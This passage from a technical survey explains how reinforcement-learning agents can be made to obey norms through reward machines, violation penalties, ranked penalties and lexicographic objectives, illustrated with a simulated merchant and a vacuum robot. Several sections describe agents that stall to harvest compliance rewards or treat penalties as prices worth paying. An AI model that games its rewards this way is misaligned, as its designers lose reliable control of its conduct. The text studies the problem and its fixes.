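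Keeping probabilities has its own flaw, because the update treats every alarm as new evidence. If the agent pushes against a wall and stays in the same cell, its belief that it has coffee climbs from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, though it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little effect from this in their tests, but it could matter more with a norm. An agent unsure whether its payment went through could raise its belief in "clear" by standing at the till.

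Small errors also add up over time. Suppose a prohibition's automaton has a "violated" state that it can never leave, and at each step the sensor readings imply a 1% probability that the agent has just broken the rule. After 100 steps, the agent's belief that the automaton is in "violated" is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Parac and colleagues observed a similar effect when every relevant sensor was noisy. With the handwritten reward machine for the coffee task, the agent slowly accumulated false belief that the task was finished, and a reward machine learned from data did better.

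Their program, Prob-IRM, learns such machines while it trains the agent. It records the noisy labels of each run and whether the run succeeded, failed or was incomplete, and it treats this outcome as certain. It samples ten traces with definite labels from each noisy trace, using the label probabilities. A logic-learning program then searches for a simple machine that sorts most of the sampled traces correctly. When the machine's predictions fit the outcomes too poorly, Prob-IRM learns a new machine.

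In the main tests, only the sensors for the first events in a task were noisy. On three office tasks, agents trained with Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with a handwritten machine when alarms were right at least 90% of the time. At 80%, they fell behind on the hardest task, visiting four places in order. An earlier method that also learns machines but ignores noise did well in the office with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. Prob-IRM also had trouble with longer sequences. When alarms were right 80% of the time, it could handle three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. At that accuracy, all five alarms are right only about a third of the time, so the program has few error-free examples to learn from.

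For norms, this work's method for tracking probabilities is more useful than its method for learning the machine. Prob-IRM learns the machine from successful and failed runs. If a robot can steal from the shop and still complete its errand, theft doesn't affect whether the run succeeds, so the learned machine will contain no duty to pay.

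## Penalties for violations and duties that follow a breach

Rewarding an agent for compliance works badly when a duty is conditional. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop at a crossing if pedestrians are present. In LTLf this rule is an implication, which is true whenever its condition is false, so the restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues would reward a car at every step on an empty road. In experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents prolong their runs to collect such rewards and get stuck in cycles. Their normative restraining bolt instead gives no reward for compliance and subtracts a penalty for each violation.

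### The merchant and the bandits

Neufeld and colleagues test the method on a revised version of the merchant game. The merchant now collects wood from trees and ore from rocks with a single action, *extract*. When bandits attack, it can end the attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means using the action *unload* to hand over everything it carries. Trying to escape always fails in this version, and the attack continues.

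The merchant loses points for unloading anywhere except at the market. After 3,000 training episodes without norms, it took the route with the most resources and fought in the dangerous areas.

The labels now include the merchant's actions as well as facts such as "at tree", "has wood", "attack" and "sundown". A ban on cutting trees can therefore refer directly to the action *extract* instead of describing the change it causes.

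### When rewards for compliance lead to stalling

Neufeld and colleagues show the problem with a small map that contains one dangerous cell, a rock, a tree and the market. The merchant starts in the dangerous cell. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers, and the discount factor is 0.9. The bolt forbids extracting wood, with the formula $\Box(\textit{at tree} \rightarrow \neg\textit{extract})$, and gives a reward $r$ at every step at which the merchant isn't breaking this rule. To keep the calculation simple, the merchant can fight or extract and move in the same step. It has three options:

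- **Obey.** The merchant fights its way out, extracts ore at step 2 and delivers it at step 10. Its own rewards are worth $50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} = 75.37$.
- **Disobey.** It also extracts wood at step 4 and delivers both items, for $50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} = 143.04$.
- **Stall.** It stays with the bandits and keeps trying to escape. After 15 attempts its damage reaches the maximum and it loses 50 points, which are worth $-50\gamma^{15} = -10.29$.

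Obeying takes ten steps, so the compliance rewards add $6.51r$. Disobeying forfeits the reward at step 4, which is worth $\gamma^4 r = 0.656r$. Stalling takes fifteen steps, so the compliance rewards add $7.94r$.

Obeying beats disobeying only if $0.656r$ exceeds the 67.67 points the wood is worth, so $r$ must be above 103.14. Obeying beats stalling only if $75.37 + 6.51r$ exceeds $7.94r - 10.29$, so $r$ must be below 59.99. No reward satisfies both conditions.

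With a penalty $p$ for extracting wood and no reward for compliance, disobeying is worth $143.04 - 0.656p$, and the values of obeying and stalling don't change. Any penalty above 103.14 therefore makes the merchant obey. The penalty has no upper limit, because a merchant that obeys never incurs it and one that stalls gains nothing.

| Course of action | No bolt | Compliance reward of 50 | Compliance reward of 110 | Violation penalty of 110 |
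|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.37 | 401.03 | 791.82 | **75.37** |
| Disobey | **143.04** | **435.90** | 787.32 | 70.87 |
| Stall | −10.29 | 386.76 | **863.23** | −10.29 |

Obedience lowers the value of the merchant's own rewards by 47%. This is a large drop, but half of the resources on this map are off limits.

The two limits clash because Neufeld and colleagues withhold the reward only at the moment of the breach. This step in the calculation is questionable because an "always" formula stays false once it has been broken, so the ordinary automaton would withhold the reward at every later step too. The merchant would then lose $3.07r$ by disobeying, and any reward between 22.01 and 59.99 would make the merchant obey. A single reward at the end of the run, which De Giacomo and colleagues also allow, would also remove the incentive to stall.

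Under these repairs, the merchant has no compliance reward left to lose after one breach, so nothing discourages it from cutting down the remaining trees. Penalties can deter a second breach as well as the first, provided the automaton can detect it.

### Obligation as a sanction for failure

Neufeld and colleagues link their method to the logician Alan Ross Anderson's 1958 reduction of deontic logic to alethic modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. On his account, "$\alpha$ is obligatory" means that, necessarily, if $\alpha$ is false, there is a sanction. The formula needs a proposition for the sanction but no special operator for "ought".

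The normative restraining bolt turns this proposition into a number. The bolt is a set of pairs $(\psi_i, -r_i)$, where $\psi_i$ is a violation specification and $r_i$ is a positive number. The agent learns in the extended MDP, as with the original bolt, and loses $r_i$ whenever the automaton for $\psi_i$ registers a violation. Because each norm has its own penalty, an agent that has violated one norm still has a reason to comply with the others. With a single sanction that either applies or doesn't, a merchant that has already incurred it by entering a dangerous area would face no further penalty for fighting.

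A designer who has a compliance specification can negate it to get the violation specification. "Always, if $\beta$ then $\alpha$" becomes "eventually, $\beta$ and not $\alpha$". If $\beta$ is the trigger, $\alpha$ the duty and $\delta$ the deadline, the specifications are:

| Obligation | Violation specification | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$ | Someone rides a bicycle without a helmet. |
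| Maintenance | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\delta\ U\ \neg\alpha))$ | After take-off, a passenger unbuckles before the seat-belt sign goes out. |
| Achievement | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha\ U\ \delta))$ | The month ends before the borrower has returned the book. |

The formulas also settle borderline cases. The passenger must still be wearing the belt at the step when the sign goes out, because "until" requires the deadline to be absent only at the steps before the belt comes off. The borrower must return the book at least one step before the month ends. If the run stops before the deadline, there is no violation, even if the borrower never intended to return the book.

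Neufeld and colleagues tested an achievement obligation that required the merchant, once it was at home, to reach the market before sundown. With a penalty of 50 for failing, the merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

### Resetting the automaton after a breach

An "eventually" formula stays true once it becomes true, so its automaton enters a violated state and never leaves. If the agent lost points at every step in this state, a merchant that cut down one tree would keep losing points until the end of the run, whether or not it cut down another. Neufeld and colleagues therefore apply the penalty and then move the automaton to another state.

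For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its initial state after a violation. The merchant receives one penalty for each tree it cuts. A borrower who misses the deadline also receives one penalty, and the automaton then behaves as if nobody had borrowed the book. The borrower then has no reason to return the book after the deadline, so a library that still wants it back has to add another norm.

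For maintenance obligations, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation. Suppose a passenger unbuckles a few minutes after take-off. The automaton returns to "in force" after every unbelted step, so the passenger receives a penalty at each one until the belt is on again. If it returned to its initial state instead, it would lose the information that the plane had taken off, and the passenger would receive only one penalty.

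The definition that Neufeld and colleagues later gave for this reset has two odd consequences. First, the automaton can leave "in force" only at a step when the sign is out and the belt is on, so a passenger who unbuckles early and never buckles up again is still penalized after the sign has gone out. Second, if the passenger is already unbelted at take-off, the violation happens at the same step as the trigger. The automaton then returns to its previous state, which is "not in force", and the passenger is penalized once but can stay unbelted for the rest of the flight without further penalty. Neither problem could appear in the published case studies, because they include no maintenance obligations. A designer could avoid both by tracking whether the duty is in force separately from whether the agent is fulfilling it.

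### Entering danger and surrendering the goods

The library's extra norm, to return the book even after the deadline, is a contrary-to-duty obligation. In AIhub's driving example, a car must keep at least 10 metres from the vehicles ahead and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. As long as the driver can't restore the gap behind, the penalty for breaking the main rule is the same whatever the driver does, so a separate penalty for failing to slow down is needed to influence the choice of action.

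Neufeld and colleagues use the same approach for the pacifist merchant. The bolt contains one pair for the ban on danger and one for the duty to hand over the goods when attacked:

$$(\Diamond\,\textit{at danger},\ -5)$$

$$(\Diamond(\textit{at danger} \wedge \textit{attack} \wedge \neg\textit{unload}),\ -120)$$

Separate penalties for these norms rank what the merchant can do after breaking the ban on danger, whereas a single LTL constraint reduces the norms to the ban itself. The merchant receives no penalty for staying out of danger, a penalty of 5 for entering it and surrendering the goods, and a penalty of 125 for entering it and fighting.

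The merchant weighs these penalties against its other rewards. For illustration, suppose it carries one item worth 100 points at the market and an attack takes one step. In one place it has to pass through danger. In another it can choose between a safe path and a dangerous one with an extra 50 points beyond the bandits. Leaving out discounting and the game's own penalty for unloading away from the market, the totals are:

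| Situation | Choice | Other rewards | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe path | Surrender the goods | 0 | −5 | **−5** |
| No safe path | Fight | 100 | −125 | −25 |
| Safe path available | Take the safe path | 100 | 0 | **100** |
| Safe path available | Enter and surrender the goods | 50 | −5 | 45 |
| Safe path available | Enter and fight | 150 | −125 | 25 |

The trained merchant behaved this way on the full map. It unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area, which it couldn't avoid, and then went around the second, although the path through it had more resources. The normative supervisor had produced similar behaviour, but it needed a theorem prover during play, whereas the bolt needs only a table of automaton transitions.

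This result required the reset. Without it, after the first area the merchant would have lost the same points for danger whether or not it entered the second, and Neufeld and colleagues note that it would then have ignored the ban.

They also had to configure the game so that the merchant kept moving towards the market, which forced it through the first dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues explain in their later paper that it could otherwise get trapped around its home. With only the ban on danger in force, it circled there until the episode ended. The test therefore shows that the merchant can choose the lesser violation once it has to enter danger, but not that it can work out for itself whether reaching the market justifies entering.

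### A permission that refunds the penalty

A strong permission is also a pair in the bolt, but with a positive number. Neufeld and colleagues forbid the merchant to extract wood, with a penalty of 100, and permit it when the merchant has none:

$$(\Diamond(\textit{at tree} \wedge \textit{extract}),\ -100)$$

$$(\Diamond(\textit{at tree} \wedge \textit{extract} \wedge \neg\textit{has wood}),\ +100)$$

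At the first tree, both formulas become true and the numbers cancel out. At the second tree, the merchant already has wood, so only the penalty applies. The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

The designer could get the same result by adding "has wood" to the condition of the ban and leaving out the permission. Keeping the permission separate lets the designer add or remove it without rewriting the ban, though the agent then has to learn again. The permission's reward must exactly equal the ban's penalty. If the permission gave 120 points, the merchant would gain 20 by using it, which would turn the permission into an incentive. If it gave 80, the merchant would still lose 20 points for a permitted act.

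The refund must also come at the same step as the penalty. Suppose a library excuses borrowers who fall ill and refunds the fine on the day of the illness, five steps before the deadline. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later fine is worth 59% of the refund, so the agent gains by falling ill.

A permission that makes an exception can be read in two ways. For the agent, the refund matches the reading in which the norm is suspended, because using the permission brings no net penalty. But the automaton for the ban still registers a violation, so an inspector who counts violations has to subtract the permitted ones.

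### Repairs and ranked alternatives

Governatori's repair operator, $\otimes$, is another way to represent duties after a breach. In "pay on time $\otimes$ pay with interest", the second duty is a remedy for breaking the first, and a chain can include further remedies. In a normative restraining bolt, each link becomes a violation specification with its own penalty. A customer who pays on time loses nothing, one who pays late with interest loses $r_1$, and one who never pays loses $r_1 + r_2$.

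In Governatori's account, paying the interest repairs the breach and makes the outcome legal, though less than ideal, but in the bolt the customer who pays it has still lost $r_1$. A designer who wants the interest to settle the matter completely can set $r_1$ to zero, but the customer then has no reason to pay on time unless avoiding the interest is reason enough.

Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, put the ranking into the formula. They add an operator called ordered disjunction to LTLf. "$A\ \vec{\times}\ B$" means "$A$ if possible, and otherwise at least $B$". A run that satisfies $A$ has degree 1, and a run that satisfies only $B$ has degree 2. The number of possible degrees, here two, is the formula's optionality, and the dissatisfaction score is

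$$d = \frac{\text{degree}}{\text{optionality} + 1}$$

with a score of 1 for a run that satisfies neither. If $A$ is "never enter danger" and $B$ is "always surrender the goods when attacked", the scores are 1/3 for staying out, 2/3 for entering and surrendering, and 1 for entering and fighting.

They also add a prioritized conjunction, written &, to combine several rankings. Suppose the merchant should also reach the market before sundown or, failing that, later, but staying out of danger has priority. The combined formula has four degrees. Staying out of danger and arriving late (degree 2) is better than entering danger, surrendering the goods and arriving on time (degree 3).

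A program translates the whole formula into a weighted automaton, in which the weights along a run add up to the run's degree. It then computes the policy with the lowest expected score. The designer never has to choose a penalty, but the program needs a model of the environment, whereas Q-learning can train a merchant without one.

The ranking is also less strict when outcomes are uncertain. A policy that always enters and surrenders scores 2/3. A policy with equal chances of staying out of danger and of entering and fighting also has an expected score of 2/3. If the chance of staying out is slightly higher, the gamble has the better expected score, so the agent risks the worst outcome to avoid the middle one.

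The score also does not count repeated breaches. Once the merchant has passed through the unavoidable dangerous area, "never enter danger" is false for the rest of the run, so entering the second area and surrendering again leaves the score at 2/3. The normative restraining bolt imposes another penalty of 5, so its merchant has a reason to avoid the second area.

### Whether a penalty turns a duty into a price

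A merchant that adds up rewards and penalties will break any norm if the gain is large enough. In the illustration above, suppose the extra resources beyond the bandits are worth 150 points instead of 50. Entering and surrendering the goods now earns 145, while the safe path still earns 100, so the merchant accepts the 5-point penalty and enters the dangerous area. It treats the ban as a fee for entering, which is open to the same objection as a fee for murder.

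For some norms, a violation should be allowed if the agent compensates for it. Neufeld notes that the pacifist norms can be read this way, with negotiating as full compensation for entering danger. The objection applies only if negotiating merely makes a bad situation less bad, since then the merchant shouldn't be free to enter danger just because it will negotiate.

The usual reply is to raise the penalty until it exceeds any possible gain. In the illustration, a penalty above 50 for entering danger is enough to keep the merchant on the safe path. If incurring the penalty is never worthwhile, the agent behaves as it would if the act were ruled out. The lexicographic order in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* is a stronger reply, because no number of points can outweigh a violation.

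Raising the penalty answers the objection only for a particular environment. In the small map with the tree, the penalty had to exceed $50 + 100\gamma^6 = 103.14$, because the merchant delivers the wood six steps after extracting it. If the market were one step from the tree, cutting the tree down would be just as wrong, but the penalty would have to exceed $50 + 100\gamma = 140$, so the penalty of 110 that worked before would fail.

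The penalties therefore reflect how much the agent stands to gain from a violation, not how serious the violation is. The pacifist merchant receives a penalty of 5 for entering the bandits' territory, which breaks its main duty, and 120 for fighting them, which breaks the secondary one. The second penalty has to be larger because fighting saves the merchant's goods. Neufeld and colleagues later calculated that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 would have been enough for the same norms.

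A bolt's penalty still differs from a price, but the difference lies outside the agent. A driver who cares only about money will treat a fine and a tax of the same amount alike, but the authority that collects them treats them differently because it wants to stop the conduct it fines. The violation specification preserves this distinction by recording which norm the agent broke and how often. If the merchant keeps entering danger despite the penalty, the designer can see this and raise the penalty.

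Making every penalty prohibitive would also be a mistake, because people sometimes have good reasons to break a rule that nobody wrote an exception for. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) proposes a bolt that permits violations when the values behind the norms justify them. For example, an agent might break a speed limit that exists to protect life if speeding would save one, but not if it would only make a delivery more profitable.

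A prohibitive penalty is also hard to guess. Neufeld and colleagues chose the merchant's penalties by trial and error, and could tell whether a penalty was high enough only by training the agent and watching what it did.

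## Calculating penalties that put important norms first

Setting penalties by trial and error gets harder with each norm a designer adds, because a penalty that is high enough on its own may be too low once a conflicting norm is added. Neufeld and colleagues address this with the ordered normative restraining bolt. The designer ranks the violation specifications by importance, and a program calculates penalties that make the agent respect the ranking. The calculation builds on a technique for finding the smallest weight that makes ethical behaviour worthwhile. An earlier planner, developed separately, also weighs conflicting norms, but its designer has to supply the weights.

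### A vacuum robot that may suspend its norms

*Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* defines a norm conflict as any situation where the agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms. Every policy scores zero in a conflict, so maximising this probability alone doesn't separate good policies from bad ones. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) instead let the agent suspend a norm and incur a penalty.

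Each norm is an LTL formula with a weight. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends one, that norm's automaton skips the step and stays in its current state, and the agent receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight. A penalty at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A program then computes the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

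Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum robot with $\gamma = 0.99$ and four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 = 2.97$ and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass is on the floor, and a person walks into the room with probability 0.125 at each step. The expected penalty for leaving the glass for one step is at least $1 + 0.125 \times 40{,}000 = 5{,}001$, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

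In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives. The penalty for interrupting is $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 = 3.96$, and the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up.

That decision depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200 and the total would be 203.98, so the robot would vacuum. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, but they found no clearly better option. A fixed time horizon is similarly short-sighted, and an average penalty per step would ignore temporary violations.

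The weights come close to a strict ranking that puts avoiding injury first, then avoiding damage, then cleanliness. Leaving rooms dirty forever adds up to a penalty of 100, which is less than the penalty for one instance of damage. Causing damage at every step adds up to 20,000, which is less than the penalty for one injury. But the ranking fails when the injury is unlikely. A 0.4% chance of injuring someone has an expected penalty of 160, which is less than the penalty for one instance of damage, so the robot would accept that risk to avoid certain damage.

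The designer has to choose these weights. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, a follow-up by Kasenberg and Scheutz, proposes learning them from demonstrations. The planner also requires the environment's transition probabilities, and the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms.

### Environments that make ethical behaviour pay

The vacuum robot is rewarded only for obeying its norms. If an agent also earns other rewards, the weights must be large enough to override those too. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a problem for the designer of the agent's learning environment. In the first step, reward specification, the designer writes an ethical reward alongside the agent's own. In the second, ethical embedding, a program combines the two into a single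 reward, so that an agent using ordinary Q-learning will learn to behave ethically.

The running example is the public civility game, in which two agents travel to work and rubbish blocks one agent's path. That agent can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit and hurt the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. To illustrate the embedding, suppose throwing earns 10 points and hurts the other agent half the time, while using the bin earns 7 and hurts nobody. If each injury carries a penalty of $w$ points, throwing earns $10 - 0.5w$ points on average, so the agent uses the bin when $w$ is above 6.

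The method assumes that ethical behaviour is possible, so it doesn't cover cases in which every option breaks a norm. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several values, which the designer can then rank. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated car with three values: safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own objective). The car learns different behaviour when the designer changes the order of the values.

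Neufeld and colleagues adapt the 2023 version. They object that people can make mistakes when writing an ethical reward by hand, so they use the restraining bolt's automata instead. Each norm becomes a separate objective with a reward of −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. The designer can still make a mistake in the formula, but no longer has to decide how much reward each act should get.

### From a ranking to a set of penalties

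With these rewards, the agent has one Q-function for each norm and one for its own task. Neufeld and colleagues aim for a prioritized compliance policy, which has the fewest violations of the top norm of any policy. Among the policies that tie on that norm, it has the fewest violations of the second, and so on down the list. The agent's own reward decides only between policies that tie on every norm.

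Suppose a merchant must reach the market before sundown and, less importantly, must stay out of danger. It has three policies, and for simplicity there is no discounting:

| Policy | Late arrivals | Entries into danger | Own rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Rich route | 0 | 2 | 150 |
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 70 |

The ranking favours the short route. Staying near home violates the top norm, and the rich route violates the lower one twice.

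In a real problem, a program first has to find the policies worth comparing. Ordinary value iteration computes the highest total reward that can be obtained from each state by working backwards from the states that can follow it. Convex hull value iteration does the same with sets of vectors, where each vector lists a policy's totals for all the objectives, like a row of the table. For each action, the program takes the vectors of the possible next states, discounts them, averages them, weighted by probability, and adds the immediate rewards. It then merges the sets for all the actions and discards every vector that would not be best under any choice of weights. The policies whose vectors remain form the convex hull.

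All three policies in the table remain. A fourth policy averaging 1.5 entries into danger and 110 points would drop out. It would earn more than the short route and enter danger less often than the rich one, but for any penalty, at least one of those two would have a higher total.

The program then picks out the policy that the ranking favours and uses linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints, to find the smallest penalties that make it the best. If $r_1$ is the penalty for arriving late and $r_2$ the penalty for entering danger, the problem is to minimise $r_1 + r_2$ subject to

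$$100 - r_2 \ge 150 - 2r_2 + \epsilon$$

$$100 - r_2 \ge 70 - r_1 + \epsilon$$

with both penalties above zero. The first constraint makes the short route better than the rich one, and the second makes it better than staying near home. The margin $\epsilon$ rules out ties. With $\epsilon = 1$, the solution is $r_2 = 51$ and $r_1 = 22$. The three policies are then worth 49, 48 and 48, so the merchant takes the short route.

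The norm against being late is more important but has the smaller penalty, because the merchant already has a reason to obey it. Going to the market earns 30 points more than staying near home, which offsets most of the 51-point penalty for the danger on the way. The penalty for being late only has to make up the difference. The merchant gives up 50 points by avoiding the rich route, and only the penalty for danger can outweigh that loss.

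Like the hand-set penalties, neither number measures importance, and the ranking holds only while the rewards stay the same. If market prices fell and both routes earned 5 points less, the routes would be worth 44 and 43 while staying near home would still be worth 48, so the merchant would break its most important norm. A larger $\epsilon$ would allow for small changes like this and for errors in the learned Q-values.

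### What the four theorems guarantee

The first two theorems are about norms that don't conflict. A maximally compliant policy does as well as possible on every norm at once, from every state. Theorem 1 shows that such a policy minimises the discounted count of violations of each norm. This follows almost directly from the definition, since maximising a sum of −1s is the same as minimising a sum of 1s.

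Theorem 2 shows that a maximally compliant policy exists if, in every extended state, at least one action is optimal for all the norms. The merchant example does not meet this condition because, when the merchant is at home, the best action for arriving on time leads through danger and the best action for avoiding danger is to stay.

Theorem 3 does not require the condition. If the designer puts the norms in a strict order, a prioritized compliance policy always exists, even when the norms conflict. Theorem 4 shows that any policy that is optimal for the agent's rewards minus the calculated penalties is a prioritized compliance policy.

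These guarantees apply to an optimal policy, which Q-learning approaches only after enough training, so they don't limit violations while the agent is learning. The full linear program includes constraints for every extended state, but Neufeld and colleagues used only those for the start state in their experiments. That is enough for an agent that follows an optimal policy from the start state. But if something pushes the merchant off its path, the penalties may be too low for where it ends up, such as beside a tree close to the market.

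The count that the theorems minimise is also discounted, so distant breaches weigh less, as they do in norm-guided learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, a breach 20 steps away counts about 12% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also favours delaying an unavoidable breach, since a delay of seven steps cuts its weight by about half. Under a strict order, no loss of reward can justify committing it sooner. By this definition, the merchant should enter the dangerous area as late as its deadline allows.

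### The merchant with a deadline

In the main test on the merchant game, Neufeld and colleagues used the two norms from the example, with the deadline ranked above the ban on entering danger. The program calculated a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, so the lower-ranked norm again got the higher penalty.

After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, which it couldn't avoid on the way to the market, and went around the second, although the path through it had more resources. In the earlier tests with hand-set penalties, Neufeld and colleagues had to force the merchant towards the market, but here the ranking gave it an incentive to go there. They still forced it towards the market when they retested the duty to surrender goods to the bandits.

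The calculation for these two norms took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor and needed up to 256 GB of memory. All the other computations ran on a machine with 16 GB. Computing the convex hull is the demanding part because, in the worst case, the hull contains every policy that assigns one action to each state. With four actions and ten states, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, such policies. Each norm also multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. The program can leave out states the agent can never reach, and the automata for most norms are small, but Neufeld and colleagues concede that the method is computationally demanding and needs more efficient algorithms before anyone can test it in more complex environments.

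The calculation's use is also limited because value iteration needs the environment's transition probabilities, although the agent's own Q-learning doesn't. Once the program has the convex hull, it has also worked out how well the best policy does from each state, so the agent then takes thousands of episodes to learn what the program has in effect already found. The penalties are more useful when the designer and the agent are separate, as in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' approach, because a designer with a good simulator can calculate them once and attach them to any agent that learns from rewards.

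### Suspending a norm after training

Because each norm has its own Q-function, the designer can switch it off without training the agent again. At step $t$, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \sum_i f_i(t)\, r_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is for its own rewards, $Q_i$ is minus the expected discounted count of violations of norm $i$, and $f_i(t)$ is 1 while the norm is in force and 0 while it is suspended. The program may have to solve the linear program again for the remaining norms, but it can reuse the convex hull.

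Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a ban on extracting wood and a permission to extract it when the merchant has none. The permission took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, extracted wood from the second once the permission applied, and obeyed the ban from then on. The program calculated a penalty of 88.1 for the ban, which the permission offset in full. The theorems don't cover this offset because they assume that every weight is positive.

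They also don't cover the agent's behaviour after a norm is switched off. The remaining Q-values predict what will happen if the agent keeps following the policy it learned with that norm in force. Suppose the designer permanently lifts the ban on wood. A merchant standing next to a tree will cut it down, since the Q-value of that action includes the points for the wood. But the Q-value of walking towards a distant tree doesn't include those points, because the trained policy would leave the tree standing. The merchant will therefore take wood from trees on its route without making a detour for others. If the Q-values are accurate, this behaviour is at least as good as the old policy under the new norms, but it may not be optimal. Adding a norm that the agent has never trained with still requires training a new Q-function.

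### Ranking the objectives directly

An agent can also apply the ranking itself, as the lexicographic agent in norm-guided learning did with its two Q-functions. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm for any number of objectives, which keeps a Q-function for each one and filters the available actions in order of priority:

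1. Keep the actions whose value for the top objective is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best.
2. Among these, keep the actions within $\tau$ of the best for the second objective, and continue down the ranking.
3. Choose at random among the actions that remain, apart from occasional random exploration.

In the merchant example, the first filter removes "stay near home" and the second removes the rich route. Neither filter uses points, so a change in market prices can't reverse the ranking. When the agent updates the Q-values for a lower objective, it considers only next actions that pass the higher filters.

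Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the rewards must be bounded. Every discount factor must be below 1, unless every policy is certain to reach an end state. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable speed while the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Finally, the tolerance must satisfy

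$$0 < \tau < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \ne a'} |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a')|$$

where $q_i$ is the true value for objective $i$.

The last condition presumably refers to the smallest gap between values that differ, which, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, a designer generally can't know in advance. Taken literally, the condition rules out the cases in which a ranking is useful. If two actions both lead to no violations, their values are equal, so the smallest gap is zero and no tolerance qualifies. If no two actions ever have equal values, only one passes the first filter and the lower objectives have no effect.

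They therefore also prove a weaker result for any tolerance $\tau$. In the limit, the agent's loss on the top objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 1, which equals the loss from one immediate violation. The filter would also treat an action that leads to a single violation 22 steps later as equal to a compliant one, because $0.9^{22}$ is slightly less than 0.1.

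A second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly, usually with a neural network. These algorithms improve the top objective quickly and the lower ones more slowly, and they raise the weight of a higher objective whenever performance on it drops. In effect, they search for suitable penalties during training, without a model of the environment or a convex hull. But their guarantees are usually weaker, because the policy may settle at a local optimum, where small changes don't help even though a very different policy might do better.

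Skalse and colleagues compared both families with other safe learning methods in three simulated environments, with ten runs for each algorithm:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** The agent had to keep the cart inside a safe region. All the ranking algorithms learned fairly safe policies. The Q-learning version earned the most reward of the safer agents, about as much as agents trained without the safety objective.
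- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** At each step there was a 10% chance of a push in a random direction. The Q-learning version was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-adjusting versions earned the most and were about as safe as most of the other methods.
- **Driving through a busy junction.** No algorithm caused fewer collisions than an agent that moved at random, but they all got better at reaching the destination.

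Skalse and colleagues call the result at the junction a graceful failure, because the agent still improves on its second objective. That may be reasonable for a robot whose top objective is out of reach, but a designer wouldn't want it in a car that can't avoid collisions. On randomly generated problems, training time grew more slowly than the number of objectives, so this approach is far more practical than computing a convex hull when there are many norms.

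A designer may want to tolerate a certain level of violations instead of demanding the minimum. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, an older method, allows this by treating all values above a set threshold as equal. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the method lacks the convergence guarantee of ordinary Q-learning and performs badly on many problems, including common ones where the main objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the path taken.

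One problem is that Q-values reflect only future outcomes. Suppose the merchant may enter danger at most once. At home, it rejects the rich route, which has two entries. But once it has crossed the first dangerous area, the path through the second has only one entry left, which is within the threshold. The merchant takes it and ends up with two. Adding a count of past violations to the state would solve this problem but would enlarge the state space. Tercan and Prabhu instead propose a policy-adjusting method, which improves the most important objective still below its threshold while limiting any loss on more important objectives. They note that Skalse and colleagues avoid the difficulties of thresholds only by allowing almost no slack on the higher objectives.

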